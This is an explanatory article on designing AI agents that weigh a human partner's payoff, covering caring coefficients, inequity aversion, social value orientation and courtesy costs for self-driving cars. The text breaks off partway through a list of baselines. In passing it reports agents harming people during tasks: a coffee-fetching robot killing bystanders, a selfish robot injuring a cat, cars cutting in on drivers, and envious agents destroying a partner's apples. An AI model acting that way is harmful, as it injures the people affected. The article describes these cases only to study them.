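# Considerate AI partners: how agents can take a human partner's interests into account

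## What does it mean for an AI agent to be considerate of a human partner?

An AI agent is considerate if, beyond what its own task requires, it takes into account how its choices affect its partner's payoff (a number for what the partner gets from an outcome) or ability to act. An agent is any AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as a household robot, a self-driving car or a program that negotiates prices. The partner is a person who works with the agent, trades with it or just uses the same road. Researchers in game theory, experimental economics and machine learning study how much the person's interests should count in the agent's decisions, and when the agent should make its cooperation depend on what the person does.

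*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a kitchen shared by students in a university dormitory. The robot can cook an excellent dinner and still leave the pans dirty, finish the milk that somebody wanted for breakfast, and get traces of peanut into a jar that a student with a severe allergy will open next. A measure of how good the dinner was would not capture any of these problems. A considerate robot cleans up right after cooking, leaves some milk if others are likely to need it, and keeps one person's ingredients out of another's.

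So considerateness is more than doing well at a joint task. The students in the example have no joint task with the robot and only come in afterwards.

Being considerate also requires less than obedience. According to Alamdari and colleagues, a considerate agent need not conform to other people's preferences, or even to social norms. It pursues its own goals, but in a way that contributes to the welfare of everyone affected and leaves the others able to pursue theirs. If a student would rather the robot never touched the stove, the robot can weigh that wish and still use the stove. It has reason to follow the norm of cleaning up because the next cook benefits.

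The phrase "ability to act" in the definition covers harm that doesn't damage anyone's property. *Be Considerate*, an earlier paper by the same group (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), describes an agent that takes a tool from a workshop's shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after it last needed it. The tool is undamaged, but the other workers cannot do their jobs. The paper treats such cases as a symptom of incomplete instructions, because a designer who specifies only one goal has in effect told the agent that nothing else matters. In an extreme example, which the paper takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot going to fetch a coffee kills everyone standing between it and the counter.

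Considerateness comes in degrees. The number that fixes the degree is the caring coefficient, written λ, which says how much the partner's payoff counts in the agent's objective. At zero the agent is oblivious to the people around it, and as the number rises it gives up more of its own payoff for theirs. (How to write this into a formula is the matter of the next section.)

### Payoffs, games and the prisoner's dilemma

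Many of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, to maximize its total reward, or payoff. If the robot chef's reward depends only on the quality of the dish and the minutes spent on it, the milk affects its payoff only as an ingredient.

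In game theory, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends partly on what the others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the parties' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all parties receive the same payoff, so the only difficulty is coordination. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. All games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

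*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses road traffic to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Drivers have to settle which side of the road to use, and it hardly matters which, as long as they all pick the same one. But they also have to keep to that side when crossing over would get them past a slow lorry, and then the individual driver's interest conflicts with everyone else's. Dafoe and colleagues add the example of a driver who blocks the street while waiting for a parking space. He would gladly let the others through if he could be sure that none of them would take the space.

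Mixed motives are the normal case. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 different games they could be playing. Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Ideally, a Nash equilibrium would also be Pareto-optimal, but the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in the field, is famous because its equilibrium is not.

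In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) call the version below the traditional one in *Cooperating with machines*. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

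If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal, because both parties would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The outcomes in which one party gets 5 and the other gets 0 are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality does not rule out an arrangement in which the human partner gets nothing.

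According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Richard Dawkins suggested a further condition for repeated play: mutual cooperation should earn the pair more than taking turns as the lone defector. These payoffs meet that condition, since steady cooperation yields each party 3 a round and taking turns yields an average of 2.5.

### Three grounds for cooperating

The robot chef might leave half a litre of milk in the fridge for any of three reasons, and the result would look the same in each case. It may expect that students who find the fridge empty will lock away the eggs it needs next week. Its objective may give weight to the students' breakfasts. Or its policy may be to treat people as they have treated it, and the students left milk for it yesterday.

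A robot's motive affects what it does when circumstances change. A robot that acts for its own long-run advantage has no reason to leave any milk on the last day of term. A robot that cares about the students' payoffs still leaves milk that day, even for the student who always empties the carton. A robot that reciprocates stops leaving milk for that student but keeps leaving it for the others, including on the last day.

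In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can have reason to cooperate out of self-interest alone. If its partner cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects for good, an agent that defects in all ten rounds scores 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14, while an agent that always cooperates scores 30. But self-interest favors cooperation only while later rounds remain, since the agent would score 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

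An agent can care about its partner without expecting to meet them again. If it values its partner's points as much as its own, it will cooperate with a cooperating partner even in a single round, because cooperating yields a combined 6 points and defecting yields 5. But it will also cooperate with a defector, because cooperating yields a combined 5 points (0 for itself and 5 for the partner) and defecting yields 2. This leaves it open to exploitation, in which one party defects to take advantage of another that keeps cooperating.

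Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A merely self-interested agent may do the same as long as the game continues, so observers easily confuse reciprocity with self-interest. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Fairness and Retaliation*, reserve the term for people who repay kindness and punish hostility even when they expect no material gain. They also distinguish it from altruism, which is kindness that does not depend on the other side being kind.

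Their evidence that reciprocity in this strict sense exists comes from experiments in which participants don't expect to interact again. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. People very often reject offers of less than 30 percent, even though rejecting costs them money. In the trust game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient may send some back. Many do, and they frequently return more when they have received more. Across several such studies, between 40 and 66 percent of participants made reciprocal choices, while between 20 and 30 percent behaved completely selfishly.

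Fehr and Gächter tested the point most directly in a third experiment. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or invest in a common project. Each invested token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so individuals earned more by keeping a token even though the group earned more if they invested it. Afterwards, participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In one version, the groups stayed together for ten rounds. In the other, no two people met twice, so nobody could benefit later from having punished a free rider. People punished free riders almost as heavily among strangers as in the lasting groups, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

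Why people do this is less settled. Fehr and Gächter report that some researchers attribute it to a dislike of unequal payoffs, others to a response to the other person's intentions, and others to error. The question is easier in one way for an artificial agent, because its designer can look up the objective he gave it, although the agent's human partner sees only what it does.

In Alamdari and colleagues' model of the kitchen, the students follow fixed policies whatever the robot does, so they cannot repay it or learn to take advantage of it. The model is therefore a pure case of care, but it leaves out most of what makes dealing with people difficult.

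### Where the subject comes from

Experiments on cooperation are about as old as the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematician Albert Tucker presented in a lecture at Stanford around 1950. The game theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments in the same period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, neither his tutored nor his untutored players behaved as backwards induction would predict. (Backwards induction starts from the last round, where players do better by defecting, and concludes that they should defect in all the earlier rounds as well.) Economists later studied such departures from self-interest under the name of social preferences, a field that includes the games Fehr and Gächter describe.

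Computer science became involved through Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who around 1980 invited people to submit programs for tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was Tit for Tat, a very short program that reciprocates its opponent's moves. Human-agent teaming developed separately, out of work on people who operate machines together with other people. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) describes its subject as humans and agents who communicate back and forth "to pursue shared goals", a description that depends heavily on the goals being shared.

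In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed bringing these strands together as "Cooperative AI", research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They based part of their case on how often different fields cited studies of pure conflict. These studies received about 10 to 15 percent of the citations to work on several interacting agents in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 percent in economics. Two years earlier, Crandall and colleagues had similarly complained that most milestones in AI involved either beating people or working with them towards a single goal, although much of life involves neither.

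Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" problems. In a vertical problem, one person is in charge and the machine should do what that person wants. Even if the designers succeed completely and the two have a pure common interest, the machine still needs to be considerate, because the person in charge is rarely the only person affected. The robot chef can do exactly what the person who ordered dinner wants and still use up a neighbour's milk. In a horizontal problem, several people's preferences count and none of them has the final say. An agent that acts for one person among others is in that position most of the time.

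### What a shared score leaves out

Most experiments on human-AI teams give the human and the agent a single shared score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) formally describes this usual set-up as one where both have the same reward function, R. If the agent also counts its partner's payoff with weight λ, it maximises R + λR, or (1 + λ)R, which has the same best policies as R. A wholly selfish agent and a deeply caring one therefore have the same best policies, so no score from such an experiment can distinguish them.

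The people in these experiments have interests that the score does not record, such as not doing all the work, which makes it an even worse measure of how considerate an agent is. Biswas and colleagues examined four leading methods for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soups against the clock. They counted successful hand-overs, in which one player puts down an onion, the other picks it up, and the onion ends up in a soup. They used two kitchens, one where the players needed each other to make soup and one where each could make it alone.

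When the agents partnered with student volunteers, the score correlated strongly with the number of useful hand-overs in the kitchen where the players needed each other (0.81), but barely in the kitchen where help was optional (0.19). Agents trained with one method, COLE, averaged a score of 57 with about 11 useful hand-overs where help was necessary, and 76 with about 2 where it was optional. People still started hand-overs where help was optional, but the agents ignored between 70 and 98 percent of them, depending on the method, compared with around 40 percent where help was necessary.

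The sample was small, a few dozen students at one university, but the gap is wide. In a preliminary test, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for useful hand-overs to the training reward, and the agents made more of them with no clear drop in score. This makes the agent a better teammate but not a considerate one in the sense defined above, because the bonus rewards every useful hand-over, including one that the person would rather have done without.

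*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) examined which AI teammates 241 participants preferred in Hanabi, a card game that players win or lose together. The variety of an agent's actions, for instance, predicted their preferences better than the final score did.

To test whether an agent gives weight to a person's payoff, an experimenter needs a situation where the two payoffs conflict. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. An agent that leaves such a coin gives up 1 point to spare its partner a loss of 2, and observers can count the coins it leaves.

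McKee and colleagues trained some agents to pursue only their own reward and others to aim for an equal split between the two players. The selfish agents quickly learned to pick up every coin, and the pair's combined score stayed near zero. The equal-split agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they came to avoid coins of the wrong colour, and the combined score rose markedly. The researchers knew what each agent was aiming for because they had written its objective. An agent whose objective is unknown might leave a coin for its partner only to get a favour in return. Ruling that out requires testing the agent with a partner who can't repay it, like the strangers in Fehr and Gächter's groups.

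## How can a partner's payoff be written into an agent's objective?

The simplest objective that takes a partner into account is a weighted sum. The agent multiplies its partner's payoff by the caring coefficient λ and adds the result to its own payoff:

U = own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

At λ = 1 a point for the partner counts as much as a point for the agent, and above 1 it counts for more. A negative λ produces an agent that will give up points of its own to harm its partner, a misuse that Alamdari and colleagues point out.

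Other researchers subtract a penalty when the two payoffs are unequal, or when the ratio between them misses a target. All three formulas can produce an agent that looks generous, but they differ in how the agent should treat a partner who defects and who should do the unpleasant work.

### Weighted sums

In Alamdari and colleagues' basic set-up, the agent finishes its task and leaves, and only then do other people use the place, like students who come into the kitchen after the robot has cooked. The agent gets its usual reward r at each step. At the last step it gets a supplement as well:

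r + γλF(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, γ is a discount on later rewards (the experiments set it to 1, which means no discount), and F estimates how well other people can do from there. The estimate comes from value functions. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward that somebody can expect to collect from then on. Since the agent may not know who is coming, it works with a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). Alamdari and colleagues propose several ways to turn the list into one number:

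- The expected version takes the average, F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′).
- The worst-case version takes the lowest value on the list, however improbable, F(s′) = min V(s′).
- The worst-off version works out an average for each person i separately, multiplies it by a coefficient λᵢ for that person, and takes the lowest result.

Suppose there is a one percent chance that the next student to cook has a severe peanut allergy. The expected version weights the harm by one percent, so the robot might accept the risk to save time. The worst-case version assumes that the student has the allergy. If the robot knows that Alice is the allergic student, the worst-off version counts only her outcome, no matter how much the others would gain from a quicker dinner.

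Alamdari and colleagues tried two of these versions on an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next player. With λ = 10, the expected version left the doll close to most of the other players, and the worst-case version left it where the furthest player had the shortest walk. A version that only penalized making others worse off than at the start left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one player. (That version compares the outcome with a baseline, which raises problems of its own.)

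The worst-off formula works as intended only when the values are negative. They are negative in the paper's test worlds because every step subtracts a point, so a larger λᵢ lowers a person's result toward the minimum that the formula selects. If the values are positive, a larger λᵢ raises that person's result above the minimum, and the agent stops attending to the person it is supposed to care about most.

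An agent that expects a negative supplement can also avoid it by never finishing its task. For example, a robot that would be penalized for leaving a dirty kitchen could keep cooking forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if every step gives the agent a negative reward, there is no discounting, and at least one policy is sure to finish.

### One key and two workers

When the agent and partner act at the same time, the agent can receive λ times the partner's reward at every step. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in Craft-World, a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. Two workers must each fetch wood and a hammer, unlock a factory, make a box and leave. There is only one key. The partner follows a fixed routine and loses 100 points if it cannot finish. The agent learned one of three policies, depending on λ.

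| Agent's policy | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Waits and lets the partner use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching points follow from the weighted sum. Returning the key is better than leaving with it when −25 − 33λ > −24 − 123λ, which simplifies to λ > 1/90. Waiting is better than returning the key when −33 − 25λ > −25 − 33λ, which simplifies to λ > 1.

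The agent needs to care only a little about the partner to return the key, because it gives up 1 point to save the partner 90. Waiting moves 8 points from the agent to the partner and leaves the total unchanged. In general, an agent with λ = 1 already maximizes the total, so a higher λ cannot raise the total and may well lower it.

The 1/90 threshold also depends on how the designer scores failure. If the partner lost 20 points for an unfinished box instead of 100, the agent would return the key only once λ reached 1/10. It is harder to tell whether two parties' points measure the same thing, and this problem recurs wherever an agent has to estimate what its partner wants.

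Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version where the second worker arrives after the first has left, and trained the first worker 700 times with λ between 0 and 7. The first worker returned the key whenever λ was above zero. At higher values, it gave up 12 points to carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory, and it left the key near the door where the next worker would come in. The total peaked at a middle value of λ. Beyond that, the agent gave up many points to spare its successor work that the successor could have done while losing the same number of points or fewer.

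In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) instead used a weighted average, giving weight β to the agent's own value and 1 − β to the other party's. This leads to the same choices as setting λ = (1 − β)/β. Their robot shared a room with a wandering cat and earned a point for each step it stayed in operation. It estimated the cat's value by computing what its own value would be in the cat's place. Either could injure the other in a collision. An injured cat left the room, so a selfish robot could gain by injuring it. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. They learned more slowly and broke down sooner, but eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat.

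### Care for one party at another's expense

An agent's care for one person can leave another worse off. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent, Alice and Bob are all heading for the same exit and lose a point for each step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. The agent gives Bob's payoff the same weight as its own. If λ, the weight it gives Alice's payoff, is 0, the agent walks through the garden. If λ is 1, it goes round. If λ is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to go round as well.

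If Bob would otherwise have crossed the garden once, the fence saves Alice 20 points, but the agent loses 50 and Bob has to take extra steps. Together, the three are more than 30 points worse off. The agent still builds the fence once 20λ exceeds 50 plus the points Bob loses to the detour, which happens at a λ somewhat above 2.5. Bob's payoff still has a weight of 1, but that is too small next to Alice's to prevent this. A designer who raises one person's coefficient as a precaution is also deciding how much the agent will let everyone else lose for that person's benefit.

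### Protecting what the partner is able to do

It can be easier to say what people need to be able to do than how much they would gain from doing it, so Alamdari and colleagues also describe a supplement based on options. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that a person or agent can start only in certain states. For example, the students can make an omelette only if there are eggs. The supplement is λ times the probability that the next person can start the skill they want to use.

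A test of this method used a locked mail room and five people who might want to collect a parcel. The agent has to leave the key in one of three places, and it loses a point for each step it takes. Two of the five people can get into Room 1, which is nearest, four can get into Room 2, and all five can get into the distant common area. The agent left the key in Room 1 with λ = 1, in Room 2 with λ = 5, and in the common area with λ = 25.

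Alamdari and colleagues suggest reading λ here as a budget. At λ = 5, going from 40 to 80 percent of the people is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 steps of the agent's time. At λ = 25, going from 80 to 100 percent is worth 25 × 0.2 = 5 steps.

An agent with this objective does not need to know what a parcel is worth to anyone. But it will work as hard to preserve a trivial skill as a vital one if people are equally likely to use them. Another version weights each skill by its value to the person, which again requires estimating payoffs. Some abilities are also not worth protecting. Alamdari and colleagues mention a deer whose skill is eating the vegetables in the garden, and suggest giving it a negative weight.

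### Penalizing unequal payoffs

Economists arrived at a different formula because they were trying to explain people. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. They free-ride on common projects, yet they keep cooperation stable if they can pay to punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that one assumption can account for all of this, namely that some people care about equity. Such people have inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whether they are behind or ahead. For two parties the formula is:

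U = own payoff − α × (points behind the partner) − β × (points ahead of the partner)

With one partner, an agent can't be behind and ahead at once, so at most one penalty applies. In larger groups, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the differences. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) loosely describes α as envy and β as guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people mind being behind more than being ahead, which makes α larger than β, but Hughes and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

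In Craft-World, this agent would score −24 − 99β by leaving with the key, −25 − 8β by returning it, and −33 − 8α by waiting. It would return the key from β = 1/91, almost as low a threshold as the weighted-sum agent's. But it would wait only if β were greater than 1 + α, which is impossible for an agent that minds being behind at least as much as being ahead. The agent therefore helps when it loses few points by doing so, but never transfers points to its partner without raising the total.

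Inequity aversion can also make an agent harm its partner. An agent with α above 1/7 would rather have 1 point each than 2 for itself and 9 for its partner. Hughes and colleagues observed this in a small game with two rooms, in which the player who started with fewer apples could press a button that removed the other player's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, since they had nothing to gain, but agents that were averse to being behind did. In two companion games, agents that were averse to being ahead pressed a button that gave apples to the other player, even when the apples came out of their own supply. Only the β term makes an agent considerate, so a designer who copies the whole formula from human behaviour also makes the agent envious.

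### Aiming for a ratio

Social value orientation (SVO) is a party's preferred division of payoff between itself and others, expressed as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea from psychology into an objective. They first compute the angle of the actual payoffs:

θ = arctan(others' average payoff / own payoff)

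If the agent gets everything, θ is 0°. An equal split is 45°, and if the others get everything, θ is 90°. The agent then loses points for missing its target angle in either direction:

U = own payoff − w × |target angle − θ|

The weight w sets how much the target matters. An agent with a 45° target is penalized for giving too much as well as too little. Only the ratio of the two payoffs counts, so the agent is no closer to its target when it and its partner get 100 points each than when they get 1 point each.

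Other papers use the same name for a weighted sum. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) defines the social part of the objective, for an angle φ, as cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × others' average payoff. Used on its own, this leads to the same choices as giving others' average payoff a weight of λ = tan φ, so 45° means λ = 1 and there is no target to overshoot.

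McKee and colleagues' formula also requires positive payoffs. If the Craft-World agent leaves with the key, it loses 24 points and its partner loses 123, and arctan(123/24) is about 79°. Taken literally, the formula classes this as the most altruistic of the three outcomes. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) measures the angle from moment to moment as a person and an AI system approach a point where their paths cross. It avoids this problem by defining both rewards to be always positive.

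### The formulas in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows when cooperating is the agent's best reply in a single round.

| Objective | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ > 2/3 | λ > 1/4 |
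| Inequity aversion | β > 0.4 | never |
| Target angle 45° | w > 2/45 per degree | never |
| Target angle 90° | w > 2/45 per degree | w > 1/45 per degree |

With a weighted sum, the agent scores 3 + 3λ by cooperating with a cooperator and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates only if λ is above 2/3. Against a defector, it scores 5λ by cooperating and 1 + λ by defecting, so it cooperates if λ is above 1/4. An agent with λ above 2/3 therefore cooperates with everybody, including partners who exploit it. An agent with λ between 1/4 and 2/3 behaves worse, because it cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators. It does this because cooperating with a defector gives the partner 4 more points and loses the agent only 1, while cooperating with a cooperator gives the partner 3 more and loses the agent 2.

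Other payoffs can reverse the order of the two thresholds. If a lone defector gets 4 and mutual defection pays each player 2, the agent cooperates with cooperators when λ is at least 1/3, but with defectors only when λ is above 1. Between those values it looks like a reciprocator, but it is still only weighing its own loss from cooperating against its partner's gain.

An agent whose SVO angle is at the lower end of the prosocial range would still exploit a cooperating partner in this game. According to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), psychologists class an SVO between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial. In the weighted-sum version of SVO, an angle of 25° corresponds to a λ of about 0.47, which is too low to prevent this exploitation.

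An inequity-averse agent facing a cooperator scores 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so it cooperates if β, the weight on its penalty for being ahead, exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, it scores −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting. It is never ahead in this case, so the penalty that makes it cooperate doesn't apply, and it defects whatever its coefficients are.

A 45° target has the same effect if w is large enough. Exploiting a cooperator or being exploited puts the agent 45° off target, while mutual defection puts it exactly on target. With a 90° target, the agent cooperates unconditionally once w is large enough, much like an agent with a high λ.

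The conditional agents respond only to payoffs, so they are not reciprocating in Fehr and Gächter's sense. They would treat a partner who got ahead by luck the same as one who got ahead by cheating. If both players are inequity-averse with β above 0.4, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. Neither player is tempted to exploit a cooperating partner any more, but each still needs some reason to expect cooperation.

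### What agents learn from these objectives

In a one-shot game, the agent knows exactly what its partner's choices are. In most tests with learning agents, cooperation takes many steps and its benefits come late. In Cleanup, players collect apples worth 1 point each, but the apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

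Hughes and colleagues had to adapt inequity aversion to these games because players eat apples at different moments, so an agent would count as ahead whenever it had just eaten one. They instead compared running totals of each player's rewards, with older rewards gradually counting for less. Groups of five selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead did much better, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for being ahead, which suggests that the penalty works by punishing free-riding immediately, long before the apples run out.

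In Harvest, aversion to earning less than others worked better. Even one agent with this aversion in a group of five could sustain the orchard by fining those who took too much, although the group lost a large part of its payoff to the fines.

Hughes and colleagues concede that their "guilty agents", which are averse to earning more than others, "are quite exploitable", because groups did well in Cleanup only when every member had this aversion. This seems at odds with the prisoner's dilemma, where such an agent never cooperates with a defector. A likely explanation is that cleaning the river grows apples for everyone, so an agent that has earned more than the other cleaners can't help them without also feeding the free riders.

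McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with different target angles in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest. They drew groups of five from these populations for each game. The table gives the average combined payoff of a group. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch payoff | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup payoff | Cleanup equality |
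|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents aiming for an equal split achieved almost nothing in Cleanup. They settled into the equivalent of mutual defection, which still met their target because the little they earned was split equally. The pure altruists produced far more, but a few agents received most of it. Each altruist aimed for the others to have the apples, which required some agents to eat them, and most agents worked while a small number specialized in eating. Populations with a range of high angles avoided this, and in Cleanup they also produced the most. Results varied considerably between populations, and McKee and colleagues trained only four populations of each uniform kind per game, so the ranking is more reliable than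 the exact figures.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Weighted sums are indifferent to who gets the points, and inequity aversion can be satisfied by very few points. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put both concerns into one formula:

U = (a × own payoff^ρ + (1 − a) × partner's payoff^ρ)^(1/ρ)

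The coefficient a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum with λ = (1 − a)/a. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two payoffs matters more, until the objective depends on it alone.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent with these coefficients values mutual cooperation at 3, exploiting a cooperator at about 0.01, mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at 0.84. It therefore cooperates only with cooperators, although it gives its partner's payoff more than twice the weight of its own. If ρ is raised to 0.6, the value they chose for Harvest, the agent values being exploited at about 2.8 and cooperates with everybody. Changing the fairness coefficient ρ alone can therefore change whether the agent's cooperation is conditional.

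Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. With the combined formula, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. When agents were selfish or maximized the pair's average payoff, one always ended up cleaning while the other free rode. The combined formula earned the pair 0.31 points per time step, compared with 0.18 for the agents that maximized the average, 0.14 for the inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for the selfish ones. In principle, no objective can beat maximizing the average on this measure, so the agents that did so must have failed to learn the better policy. Some concern for fairness seems to have made that policy easier to learn.

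In the normal version of Cleanup the advantage was smaller: both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion. In Harvest the pair earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the next best method. Each method was run with only one random seed, so the difference in Harvest could be due to chance.

When Wei and colleagues varied the coefficients in Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, and more fairness led the agents to share the work and the apples more evenly. With selfishness close to zero, the even sharing broke down, as it had among McKee and colleagues' pure altruists. The agents also rarely fined free riders, which Wei and colleagues count as a limitation because punishment helps to sustain cooperation among people.

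In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the ultimatum game with separate objectives for material payoff and fairness. They found that raising the pressure towards fairness led to fairer divisions. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) studies networked agents that have preferences about the social structure around them. Changing the mix of preferences consistently changed how the agents gathered apples in the games Harvest and Cleanup.

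Mohamed and colleagues compared the objectives most directly. In Cleanup with five agents, adding the others' average payoff to each agent's own produced the most apples, 1,530 per game. But the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest got no apples. The best inequity-averse agents produced about 12 percent fewer apples, but each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and got roughly a fifth of the apples.

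Those inequity-averse agents estimated for themselves how the others were doing, including what the others were likely to earn later. Agents that saw the others' actual rewards but didn't forecast later ones stopped eating apples altogether when the penalty for being ahead was strong. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that comparing current rewards misled these agents, because an agent that has just eaten an apple is well ahead of one cleaning the river, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. The same problem would arise with a human partner who invests time now for a later return.

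In their version of Harvest, with seven agents, aversion to being behind hurt the group badly when agents could see one another's actual rewards. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total averaged −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had found that the same aversion saved the orchard, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the size of the group and the strength of the penalties.

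## Compared with what has the partner been harmed?

A weighted sum counts everything that happens to the partner, even things the agent had no part in. A designer may instead want an agent that only avoids making things worse for people. This requires a baseline, a situation to compare the partner's actual outcome with. If a self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction at the same moment, the choice of baseline can determine which one waits.

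### The courtesy term

Many planning programs for self-driving cars predict what people will do and keep out of their way. More recent ones also predict how people will react, so a car can work out that a driver will brake if it cuts in, and then cut in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, responded by adding a courtesy term to the cost that the car minimizes. (A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed.)

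car's total cost = own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the baseline)

Each party's cost function covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. For each possible plan, the car predicts the driver's best response and the resulting cost to the driver. It carries out the first step of the best plan and plans again a tenth of a second later. This method assumes the car already has the driver's cost function.

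The max penalizes the car for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but doesn't reward it for leaving the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Strictly, though, loss aversion supports a smaller reward for improvements, not zero reward.

They also considered adding the driver's whole cost, but rejected this because it would penalize the car for inconvenience it had not caused. Suppose a driver in the next lane is stuck behind a slow lorry. A car that counts the driver's whole cost has a reason to drop back and let the driver out. Such situations are common on a busy road, so the car could end up driving very timidly.

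Subtracting the baseline doesn't solve this by itself. The baseline cost is fixed at any given moment, so subtracting it changes every plan's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The courtesy term differs from a weighted sum only because it is cut off at zero, and the cut-off matters only if some plan would leave the driver better off than the baseline.

### Three baselines at one junction

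Sun and colleagues tried three baselines:

- **Robot absent:** the self-driving car is not on the road at all.
- **Robot fully helpful:** the car does whatever is best for the driver.
- **Robot carrying on:** the car keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, such as holding its speed.

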